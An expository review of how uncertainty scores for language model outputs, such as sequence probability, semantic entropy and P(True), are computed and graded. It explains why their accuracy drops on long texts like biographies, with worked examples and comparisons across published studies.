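# Why short-answer uncertainty methods degrade on biographies, reports and summaries

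## How uncertainty is scored for short answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute an uncertainty score from the model's own behaviour, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. A system can use either score to withhold a doubtful answer or pass it to a person, without checking the answer against an external source such as an encyclopedia.

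An uncertainty score can describe very different kinds of output. The question "When was Ramesses IV crowned?" calls for an answer of two or three words, which is right or wrong. A biography of Ramesses IV takes several paragraphs to cover his family, reign, monuments and tomb, and some of its statements can be true while others are false. In an example from *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), sampled biographies of him agree that he was the third pharaoh of the Twentieth Dynasty but disagree about the years of his reign.

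Most of the standard scores come from work on questions like the one about the coronation, where the typical answer is under ten words, according to Zhang and colleagues. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, re-examined 19 scores and noted that most existing studies had tested them only on short questions with short answers. Researchers chose such questions largely for practical reasons. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, chose question answering because it supplies a ground truth without expensive human judges, and Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give much the same explanation. A short-answer method is an uncertainty score that its designers built and tested on answers of a few words.

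### Scores from token probabilities

To see how the scores work, suppose the correct date is 1154 BC and a model has only three possible answers to the question about the coronation: "1154 BC" with probability 0.5, "In 1154 BC" with probability 0.4, and "1149 BC" with probability 0.1. The model starts with "11" (probability 0.6) or "In" (0.4). If it starts with "11", it next writes "54" (5/6) or "49" (1/6), and then always "BC".

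The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = ∏ᵢ P(tᵢ | question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The probability of "1154 BC" is 0.6 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.5. Subtracting this probability from 1 gives an uncertainty score. In practice, people use the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum and is −0.69 in this example.

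Each further token multiplies in another factor of at most 1, so an answer can only lose probability as it grows. Length normalization adjusts for this by dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens N:

mean log-probability = (1/N) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

With three tokens, the mean log-probability is −0.23. The exponential of its negative is the perplexity, 1.26, and one divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.79. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) lists these as separate short-answer scores, but each can be calculated from the others, and all of them rank a set of answers in the same order of confidence. Kuhn and colleagues observe that length normalization has worked empirically but has little theory behind it. They interpret its use as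 a claim that the expected uncertainty of a response does not depend on its length.

Mean token entropy also counts tokens the model could have written but didn't. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one option has all the probability. At the first token of "1154 BC", the options are "11" and "In", and the entropy is 0.67. It is 0.45 at the second token and zero at the third, so the mean is 0.37. More than half of the summed entropy comes from the choice between opening with a number and opening with "In", which has nothing to do with the year the person became king.

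### Scores from several sampled responses

A second approach draws several answers at random from the same model for the same question and looks at how far they differ. In principle one would like the entropy over every possible response s:

H = −Σₛ P(s | question) log P(s | question)

For the toy model this is 0.94. A real model has far too many possible responses to add up, so researchers estimate the entropy by averaging −log P(s) over a sample of responses. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, divide each response's log-probability by its length to put responses of different lengths on the same scale. They worked on translation and speech recognition with ensembles, which are several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Later work on question answering mostly uses one model.

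The calculation behind 0.94 treats "1154 BC" and "In 1154 BC" as different outcomes, even though they give the same date. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, a three-step procedure, to remove this kind of spurious disagreement.

1. Sample a set of answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. An entailment model makes this judgement: it is a classifier that labels one text as implying, contradicting or being neutral toward another.
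3. Add up the probabilities of the answers within each group c, and compute the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ P(c | question) log P(c | question)

In the toy case, the two phrasings of 1154 BC form one group with probability 0.9, and "1149 BC" forms another with probability 0.1. Grouping the answers this way lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33, so roughly two thirds of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. The probabilities come from an illustration by Kuhn and colleagues, whose three answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London".

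The second step attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because "1154 BC" alone does not imply that Ramesses IV was crowned in 1154 BC. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand to check the grouping. The entailment model agreed with them 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, where the questions concern a supplied passage. With ten answers per question on TriviaQA, the language model gave an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when it answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not.

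Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities and instead uses the share of samples in a group as the group's probability. The method targets what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a falsehood from its training data will repeat it, and its semantic entropy will be low. In the toy case, swapping the probabilities so that 1149 BC gets 0.9 and 1154 BC gets 0.1 leaves the score at 0.33. Every score that relies on agreement between samples has this limit.

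Lin and colleagues measure degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups, where two answers count as either the same or different. They sample m answers and compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair, using either the words the two answers share or the probability that an entailment model assigns to one answer implying the other. They then treat the answers as nodes in a graph, with links weighted by similarity, and compute several scores from it.

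The degree score is one minus the average of all m² similarities between the m sampled answers, including each answer's similarity of 1 with itself. If there are three samples, one of each toy answer, and the two versions of 1154 BC have similarity 1 with each other and 0 with "1149 BC", the average is 5/9 and the uncertainty is 4/9.

The number of semantic sets is simply the count of groups, 2 in this case. For similarities that are neither 0 nor 1, Lin and colleagues generalize the count. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The graph Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and the score is

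U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L. With all-or-nothing similarities that sort the answers cleanly into groups, this comes out as exactly the number of groups, and with intermediate ones it varies smoothly. An eccentricity score uses the eigenvectors of L to place the answers in a space and measures how far they lie from their common centre.

Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which other papers often fail to do. They use uncertainty for how widely the model's answers to a question vary, and confidence for a score given to one particular answer. In the three-sample example, the question has an uncertainty of 4/9, while "1154 BC" has a confidence of 2/3 (its average similarity to the samples) and "1149 BC" has a confidence of 1/3. In their experiments, confidence was generally better than uncertainty at predicting whether an individual answer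 was right.

They also found that implication measured similarity better than the absence of contradiction did. In their example, the question is why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the ten answers include "a large flock of birds" and a remark about fleas. Few of the answers contradict one another, so a score based only on contradictions gives low uncertainty even though most of the answers are poor.

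### Asking the model

One can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to (A). In a variant, the model first sees five of its own sampled answers, described as brainstormed ideas, and is then asked about one of them. This improved the scores on all of their short-answer tasks.

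How well P(True) works depends a good deal on the model and the prompt. The probabilities bunched near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but became much more informative with twenty. Kadavath and colleagues used a model with 52 billion parameters. When Kuhn and colleagues tried the method with ten examples and models of at most 30 billion parameters, it did far worse than semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that P(True) could become more competitive in very capable models, since it seemed to improve with model size in their tests. A related but cruder method has the model write out its confidence as a number.

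*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) sorts nearly thirty uncertainty methods by what they require. White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or other internals, while black-box methods need only its text. Some methods also need extra data, either to compare an input with the training data or to train a classifier on the model's internal activations. The benchmark also separates response-level scores, which give one number for a whole text, from claim-level scores, which give one for each checkable statement in it. Sequence probability is easy to convert to a claim-level score by multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens that belong to the claim.

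### Grading a score

The most common measure of how well an uncertainty score separates correct answers from incorrect ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a model answers four questions with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answers with 0.9 and 0.6 are correct. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

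The figures are similar for real models on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues report 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the distinct meanings. Farquhar and colleagues report averages over 30 combinations of model and task, with answers about a sentence long, of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

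AUROC needs a yes-or-no label for every output. The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, also accepts graded quality. To compute it, one discards outputs from the most uncertain downward and tracks the average quality of what remains. In the four-answer example, accuracy starts at 0.50 and then runs 0.67, 0.50, 1.00 as the answers go one by one. An oracle that always threw out wrong answers first would get 0.67, 1.00, 1.00, and random discarding would stay at 0.50 on average. The ratio compares the areas under these curves:

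PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

Adding up the gains over 0.50 at each step gives 0.67 for the score and 1.17 for the oracle, and the ratio of the two is a PRR of about 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than random discarding, and 1 means it does as well as the oracle. PRR can be negative if the score tends to discard good outputs first. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a widely used software library for these scores, compares them by PRR, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) still uses it as the primary measure.

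Two plausible uncertainty scores can perform very differently. In Malinin and Gales's English-to-German translation experiment, which replaced the most uncertain outputs with reference translations instead of discarding them, the length-normalized probability of the output had a PRR of 0.46, while averaged token entropy had a PRR of only 0.28. They attribute the gap to entropy including information about tokens the model never wrote. Filtering answers by uncertainty can greatly improve the accuracy of those a user sees. When Lin and colleagues kept the half of TriviaQA questions with the lowest degree-score uncertainty, a LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 62% to around 90%.

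AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the outputs, so halving every confidence value changes neither. Calibration concerns the values themselves, so about 70% of answers with 70% confidence should be correct. Kadavath and colleagues measure expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and averaging the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Perplexities and graph scores are not probabilities, so they need converting before their calibration can be measured. Vashurin and colleagues do this by grouping outputs with similar uncertainty in a held-out set and reporting each group's average quality. When quality is graded rather than marked right or wrong, the same conversion gives the expected quality instead of the probability of being correct.

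### Measuring the truth of a biography

Grading an uncertainty score on a biography requires knowing how much of the biography is true. The usual tool is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced for this kind of text. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes two steps, which are extracting the atomic facts from the text and validating each against a reference source. An atomic fact, or claim, is a short statement that carries one piece of information.

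Take the sentence "Ramesses IV, a son of Ramesses III, was the third pharaoh of the Twentieth Dynasty and came to the throne in 1149 BC." It might break into four claims: his father was Ramesses III, he was a pharaoh of the Twentieth Dynasty, he was its third, and he came to the throne in 1149 BC. If the reference source gives 1154 BC and agrees with the rest, it supports three claims of four, and the factual precision is 0.75. In general, for a response y with a list of claims A and a reference source C,

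f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts that it does not decline to answer.

According to Min and colleagues, the formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, that every claim carries equal weight, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well.

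The original human evaluation covered a sample of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and three systems each wrote a biography of every person. The language model InstructGPT split each biography into claims, annotators corrected the split, and other annotators marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims count against the score. A biography contained between 26 and 41 claims on average and cost about 4 dollars to check. Where two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine.

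Checking claims by hand is too expensive to do at scale, so most later work uses the automatic estimator. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia for each claim and has a language model use them to judge the claim true or false. With the best variant for each system, the estimated score came within two percentage points of the human one, but that score is an average, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Using ChatGPT as the judge gave better verdicts on individual claims, yet one such variant scored ChatGPT's biographies at 65.1%, compared with the annotators' 58.3%, because it mostly erred by calling unsupported claims supported. Each wrong label also introduces an error when researchers grade claim-level scores against automatic labels. The estimator is more reliable for whole responses. In a small annotation study of their own, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between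 FActScore and human judgement.

There are two ways to grade an uncertainty score on long text. A claim-level score is graded as it would be for short answers, with AUROC or PRR computed over claims. A response-level score is compared with the response's factual precision, f(y). Zhang and colleagues compute the correlation between the two across biographies, using both the Pearson coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits the relation, and the Spearman coefficient, which compares only the ranks. Uncertainty should fall as precision rises, so a good score has a correlation close to −1.

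Factual precision does not measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. A model can therefore raise its factual precision by writing less, and an uncertainty score that tracks factual precision perfectly would still not flag the omission.

### Assumptions that short answers satisfy

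Questions like the one about the coronation meet several conditions so easily that papers seldom state them. Each condition can be tested separately on longer text.

1. The answer expresses one proposition. Farquhar and colleagues call semantic entropy "most natural" for sentences of this kind.
2. A single label, right or wrong, covers the whole answer. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, count an answer as correct when its word overlap with the reference answer passes a fixed threshold.
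3. The answers are of similar length, so that sums and averages over tokens compare like with like.
4. All the sampled responses answer the same question, so that a difference in meaning between two of them is a disagreement about the answer.
5. There is no earlier text by the model to lean on. The prefix, meaning whatever the model has already written when it produces the next token, holds at most the first few words of the answer itself.

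## How much accuracy the scores lose on long text

When researchers write that short-answer methods generalize poorly to long text, they can mean three things. Suppose a model writes biographies of ten pharaohs, and each biography gets a confidence score. The scores might rank the biographies badly, for instance by giving more confidence to one with a factual precision of 0.6 than to one with 0.9. They might rank the biographies well but be badly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.95 for biographies in which only 70% of the claims are true. Or they might be accurate in both ways but not show which claim in a biography is false, such as the year Ramesses IV came to the throne.

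A response-level score assigns the same number to every claim in a text, so it can't locate an error. This isn't a problem for a short answer that makes one claim, because only that claim can be wrong. But within a single biography, any response-level score, however good, separates true claims from false ones no better than guessing.

### Ranking whole texts

Most of the evidence concerns ranking. Three studies tested short-answer methods on biographies in much the same way. Each had several models write about people from the FActScore set, sampled further responses to the same prompts, and compared the uncertainty scores with the factual precision that an automatic grader assigned.

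Zhang and colleagues used six models and asked for at least 100 words. Bouchard and colleagues used five newer models, whose biographies averaged 80 to 96 words and 22 to 24 claims. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, used three smaller models and biographies of about 500 words. *Embedding Trust* predicted the average precision of all the responses about a person, while the other two studies predicted the precision of one response.

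Each study also compared the short-answer scores with methods designed for long text. Zhang and colleagues' LUQ splits a response into sentences and averages how strongly the other samples support each one. LUQ-Atomic does the same with claims. Bouchard and colleagues' claim-response entailment similarly averages an entailment model's probability that each sampled response implies each claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues' semantic isotropy converts every response into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning near one another, and measures how far the vectors spread out.

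The table lists the absolute Pearson correlation between score and factual precision on biographies, from the model with the lowest correlation to the model with the highest. Bhardwaj and colleagues report explained variance, which is the square of this correlation, so the last column shows the square roots of their figures.

| Score | Zhang and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
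|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.17–0.29 | | |
| Length-normalized probability or perplexity | | 0.03–0.56 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Entropy over samples, ignoring meaning | 0.32–0.44 | | 0.08–0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51–0.59 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.09–0.37 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.08–0.53 | | |
| Eccentricity | 0.02–0.50 | | |
| Degree score | 0.04–0.64 | | 0.15–0.53 |
| Sum over Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.30–0.73 | | 0.14–0.59 |
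| Lexical similarity (shared words) | 0.38–0.70 | | |
| BERTScore | | 0.54–0.67 | |
| LUQ or LUQ-Atomic | 0.60–0.85 | | 0.44–0.81 |
| Claim-response entailment | | 0.56–0.73 | |
| Semantic isotropy | | | 0.61–0.87 |

Semantic entropy does worse than the long-text methods in all three studies, but the gap varies widely. Zhang and colleagues could compute it only for the three open models, where it was a moderately good predictor. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, it explained 13.6% of the variance in precision for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9% for Phi 3.5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Length-normalized entropy explained 5.4%, 6.1% and 0.6% for the same three models. Most of these figures are too small to be useful in practice. Text length alone can't explain why the studies disagree, because Bouchard and colleagues had the shortest biographies and their figures fall in the middle.

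How well token probabilities track precision depends even more on the model. Length-normalized probability had a correlation of 0.03 with precision for both of the Gemini models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, but 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The biographies were nearly the same length, so length again does not explain the difference well. The Gemini models reason before they answer, which may affect the probabilities of the final text, but the experiment did not test this. The plain probability score had a rank correlation of 0.49 for GPT-4o, higher than every long-text method in the study.

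Some of the scores that hold up best are crude. Lexical similarity counts the words that sampled responses share, regardless of their meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, its correlation with precision was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.70 for Yi-34B-Chat, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for LUQ. It did badly on only one model, Vicuna-33B, with 0.38 against LUQ's 0.72. BERTScore, a similar score, matches each token in one text to the most similar token in another and averages the similarities. It came within 0.01 of claim-response entailment for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and trailed it by 0.12 to 0.15 for the other three models.

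Counting semantic sets and measuring eccentricity performed much worse. With GPT-4, the number of sets and the degree score had slightly positive rank correlations with precision, so higher uncertainty went with more accurate biographies. The eigenvalue score varied by model, reaching 0.73 for Gemini 1.0 Pro but only 0.30 for GPT-3.5.

A change of subject can reverse these rankings. Bouchard and colleagues also had their models write about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, in texts of 132 to 156 words. On these texts, BERTScore, the strongest short-answer score on biographies, had correlations between −0.22 and 0.21. Semantic entropy had correlations near zero for four of the five models. Claim-response entailment also dropped, to between 0.09 and 0.50. For every model it did worse than non-contradiction, a short-answer score that averages the probability that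 whole responses do not contradict one another. Non-contradiction had correlations between 0.24 and 0.62, and for GPT-4o-mini it was the best of all the methods tested.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found something similar in texts about 1,000 subjects taken from TriviaQA. For Phi 3.5 Mini, perplexity explained 26% of the variance in precision and LUQ-Atomic explained 23%. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 9% and 3%.

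I would be wrong, then, to speak of one quantity called "the loss".

The drop in ranking depends on the model and subject as well as the length of the text, and several short-answer scores stay competitive in some cases.

### Calibration and locating errors

There is much less evidence on calibration. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set it aside because they considered matching a model's true accuracy an unrealistic standard for long text. They required only that a score rank responses correctly. Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration for the claims and sentences within a text. Their most useful result for this question concerns verbalized confidence, where the model picks a phrase such as "very good chance (80%)".

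In the biographies, the expected calibration error of verbalized confidence was between 0.09 and 0.23 for single claims and between 0.28 and 0.48 for whole sentences. A sentence contains about five claims on average, and one unsupported claim can be enough for the grader to reject the whole sentence. Only 35% of GPT-4o-mini's sentences passed, compared with 65% of its claims, and the model's stated confidence did not fall nearly enough to match. The calibration error of entailment scores rose much less, from 0.10 to 0.15 on claims to 0.13 to 0.17 on sentences.

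Bouchard and colleagues used claim-level scores to remove the half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims with the lowest confidence, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 72% to about 90%. A response-level score does not locate errors, so it can only be used to accept or reject the whole biography.

Researchers can adapt short-answer methods to score parts of a text, but the adapted versions may still be weak. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect fabricated names, dates and citations in long responses. On Llama-3.3-70B, an adapted version of semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.71. A linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, reached 0.87, and training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90.

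The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled data, but that advantage depended on the kind of data. Probes trained on long text worked well on short answers, while those trained on short answers did not perform as well on long text.

### Errors in the labels

All of these figures depend on the labels being correct. If a grader marks true claims as false, a good score will look worse than it is, and some of the apparent loss on long text will come from grading errors. Labelling errors can bias a comparison, rather than just add noise, if they are correlated with the score.

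In the harmless case they are unrelated. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled right are really wrong, a fraction b of those labelled wrong are really right, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every score's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the scores doesn't change.

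Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, examined the harmful case, where the same property of an answer influences both its correctness label and its uncertainty score. Their main example is length. Many studies label short answers by word overlap with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest sequence of words the two texts share, calculates the fraction of each text it covers, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. A long answer gets a low ROUGE-L F1 even if it is correct, because most of its words are not in the reference.

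Take the coronation question again, with the reference answer "1154 BC" and a threshold of 0.3 for counting an answer as right:

| Answer | Words | Really right? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1154 BC" | 3 | yes | 0.80 | right |
| A full sentence giving 1154 BC | 20 | yes | 0.18 | wrong |
| "1149 BC" | 2 | no | 0.50 | right |
| A full sentence giving 1149 BC | 25 | no | 0.07 | wrong |

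If the uncertainty score is just the number of words, its AUROC against the truth is 0.5, because the right answer is shorter than the wrong one in two of the four pairs. Its AUROC against the labels is 1, because both answers labeled right are shorter than both labeled wrong. Sequence probability would benefit in the same way, because it tends to fall as an answer gets longer.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using seven ways of labelling answers, four question-answering datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. Changing only the labelling method changed which uncertainty method ranked highest. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Four people rated each of 450 answers, and their ratings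 agreed best with those of the language-model judges.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that shared length bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so highly in *LM-Polygraph*. The short-answer results that people compare with biographies are therefore uncertain too. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, labelled answers with ROUGE-L. If a score's AUROC on questions was too high, its fall on long text looks larger than it is, and if the AUROC was too low, the fall looks smaller than it is.

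The experiments covered only question answering. Graders of biographies have a language model judge each claim, so long biographies do not automatically get low marks for having extra words. However, the grader and the uncertainty score could share other biases. Bouchard and colleagues compute claim-response entailment over the same extracted claims that the grader marks. A garbled claim would get little support from the sampled responses or from Wikipedia, which would make the score look more accurate than it is. This probably matters little in their data, as a manual check of 410 claims found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without their context.

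Ordinary mistakes by the grader are a bigger concern. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators check 786 claims from biographies, using anything on the internet, and compared the majority verdicts with those of three automatic graders. FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the claims. SAFE, which runs several Google searches for each claim, matched it on 84%. Their own method, BAFE, matched it on 89%. BAFE looks at a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only if the page does not support the claim.

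FActScore's figure is low for two main reasons. It checks a biography against a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects true claims that are not on that page. For example, it rejects the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, because that fact is not on Flaherty's page. It also checks each claim in isolation, and "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be verified without knowing which film.

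FActScore can still be fairly accurate for a whole biography, because claims it wrongly accepts and claims it wrongly rejects cancel out in the score. The annotators in its original validation judged claims against Wikipedia alone, so they would have rejected the Hackford claim too. Part of the 30% disagreement therefore comes from different standards for what counts as true.

The formula above shows roughly how much labelling mistakes lower the AUROC measured on claims. If half of all claims are true and labelling mistakes fall on them at random, a score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.66 with labels as accurate as FActScore's, 0.78 with SAFE's and 0.81 with BAFE's. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect score would reach only 0.70 with FActScore's labels. Bouchard and colleagues report claim-level AUROCs of up to 0.80 on biographies, so either their labels are considerably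 more accurate than FActScore's or the labelling mistakes are not random.

Some evidence suggests that the labels are better. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the claims, and GPT-4o agreed with it on 89% to 92% of the claims in a sample. The two models could still have made the same mistakes, though, and both worked from the same Wikipedia articles.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that results for response-level scores depend heavily on the grader. They graded the same biographies with FActScore and with Segment-Score, their own grader, which judges each claim in the context of the preceding ones. On Llama 3.1's biographies, LUQ-Atomic explained 66% of the variance in precision as measured by FActScore, but 38% as measured by Segment-Score. The share explained by semantic isotropy fell from 65–75% to 43–50%, depending on the embedding model. Semantic entropy's share barely changed, from 14% to 16%,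 so the long-text methods still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

### Comparing like with like

Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and its correlation of 0.31 to 0.47 on biographies are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that it has lost half its value. Semantic isotropy, for example, explains at most half of the variance in precision on Llama 3.1's biographies under Segment-Score. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues used it, with the same grader, to separate people whose biographies were more than 50% accurate from the rest, its AUROC was 0.90.

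An AUROC can be roughly converted to a correlation between the score and the right-or-wrong label by assuming that half the answers are right and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.83 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, and the 0.77 that Kuhn and colleagues report on CoQA corresponds to 0.46. By comparison, the 0.51 to 0.59 in Zhang and colleagues' study shows no loss, the 0.31 to 0.47 in Bouchard and colleagues' shows a modest one, and the results for Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini show a collapse. The conversion shouldn't be given much weight, because factual precision is a graded quantity and the assumptions were chosen for convenience, but it does show that comparing the raw numbers overstates the difference between short and long text.

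Correlations also depend on how much the texts differ in accuracy. For example, a score might equal a biography's precision plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If precision varies across biographies with a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation between score and precision is 0.80. If that standard deviation is only 0.08, the correlation is 0.47, although the score is just as accurate. This may partly explain why LUQ did worst on GPT-4, the most accurate model in Zhang and colleagues' study. GPT-4 declined about 13% of the prompts, and its remaining biographies were tightly clustered, with few cases of high uncertainty. A set of mostly famous subjects could lower the correlation in the same way.

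The fairest test would apply the same uncertainty scores to the same model and facts, once in short answers and once in a longer text, and grade both with the same metric. None of the available comparisons meets all these conditions, but several come close on some of them.

Bakman and colleagues keep the metric fixed and find a clear drop in PRR from TriviaQA to long-form generation, though the two tasks involve different facts. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC to compare short and long answers from models that handle both images and text. Token-level scores had an advantage on short answers but lost it on long ones. Scores based on the meaning of sampled responses did best on long answers. The best of these, which is related to semantic entropy and uses degrees of similarity, had an AUROC of 0.74. This again suggests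 that different scores lose different amounts of accuracy, although the questions also changed with answer length.

A comparison of "short-form" and "long-form" answers can be less relevant to biographies, reports and summaries than it sounds. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), a long-form answer is a single sentence, about six times as long as the short version. The method for judging correctness also changes, from word overlap for short answers to GPT-4 for long ones, and that change can reorder the scores.

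*UNCLE* (2025) comes closest to holding the facts fixed, because it pairs short and long questions about the same details of a subject. It tests whether a model writes that it is unsure; it doesn't test uncertainty scores. The results still show that a model's behaviour on short answers may not carry over to long ones. After training on short answers only, Llama 3 expressed uncertainty about 40% of the details in both formats, while Mistral did so for only about 0.6% in long answers.

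Bhardwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of length by cutting 1,000-word responses by Llama 3.1 to between 125 and 750 words, keeping the model, prompts and metric the same. Semantic isotropy performed fairly consistently across lengths, and with OpenAI's embedding model it improved as the texts grew. They did not report the same test for short-answer scores.

Bouchard and colleagues scored the same biographies by claim and by sentence, using the same entailment measure, and evaluated both with AUROC. For all five models, the AUROC was 0.06 to 0.12 lower for sentences than for claims. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since the two graders agreed on only 82% to 85% of sentences, and only the claim-level test left out subjective claims.

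## One score for a text that mixes true and false claims

A score for the answer "1154 BC" is also a score for the only claim that the answer makes. *LitCab* (2023), which recalibrates the confidence of language models, relies on this when it tests outputs of different lengths. It assumes that a phrase or sentence contains one idea and gives it one score, but it splits a paragraph into claims and scores each of them. Bakman and colleagues consider a single score for a long response "both impractical and undesirable", and Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, call the problem information entanglement. The argument behind these remarks has three premises and a conclusion:

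1. Researchers validate an uncertainty score by comparing it with a label for whatever it scores.
2. A long text has no single truth label, only a proportion of true claims.
3. Two texts with the same proportion can differ in which claims are false.
4. So a response-level score cannot locate an error.

### Testing the premises

Validation needs a label, but factual precision can serve as one. The score then predicts a proportion instead of the truth of an answer.

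One way to give a long text a single label is to call it right only if every claim in it is true. People often want this label for a computer program or a table of figures, but it is nearly useless for a biography. If each of 24 claims had an independent 95% chance of being true, only 29% of biographies would pass. At 72%, the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims in Bouchard and colleagues' biographies, fewer than one in 2,000 would pass. Real errors cluster, so more would pass in practice, but the label would still put a biography with one wrong date in the same class as a complete fabrication.

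Two texts with the same proportion of true claims can contain different errors. For example, two biographies of Ramesses IV could both have a factual precision of 0.75, even though one names the wrong father and the other gives the wrong year of accession. A reader who wants only the year would be misled only by the second biography.

The conclusion therefore holds, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. It is as true of LUQ's response-level score as of semantic entropy, so it can't explain why LUQ ranks whole biographies better than semantic entropy does.

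A single score can hide large differences in uncertainty between the claims in a text, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. They asked a GPT-3.5 model to name the founder of Apple in one detailed sentence. A score based on the similarity between samples gave four of the sentences almost the same uncertainty, between 0.81 and 0.84. CLUE instead extracts the separate ideas, or concepts, from all the samples. To score a concept, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that each sample implies the concept, then averages over the samples. The resulting uncertainty was close to zero for the names of the three founders, but 7.97 for Ronald Wayne's sale of his stake.

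Wayne did sell his stake, though. The concept looks uncertain because only one of the four sentences mentions it. Scoring claims separately can locate an error, but a true claim can still get the highest uncertainty.

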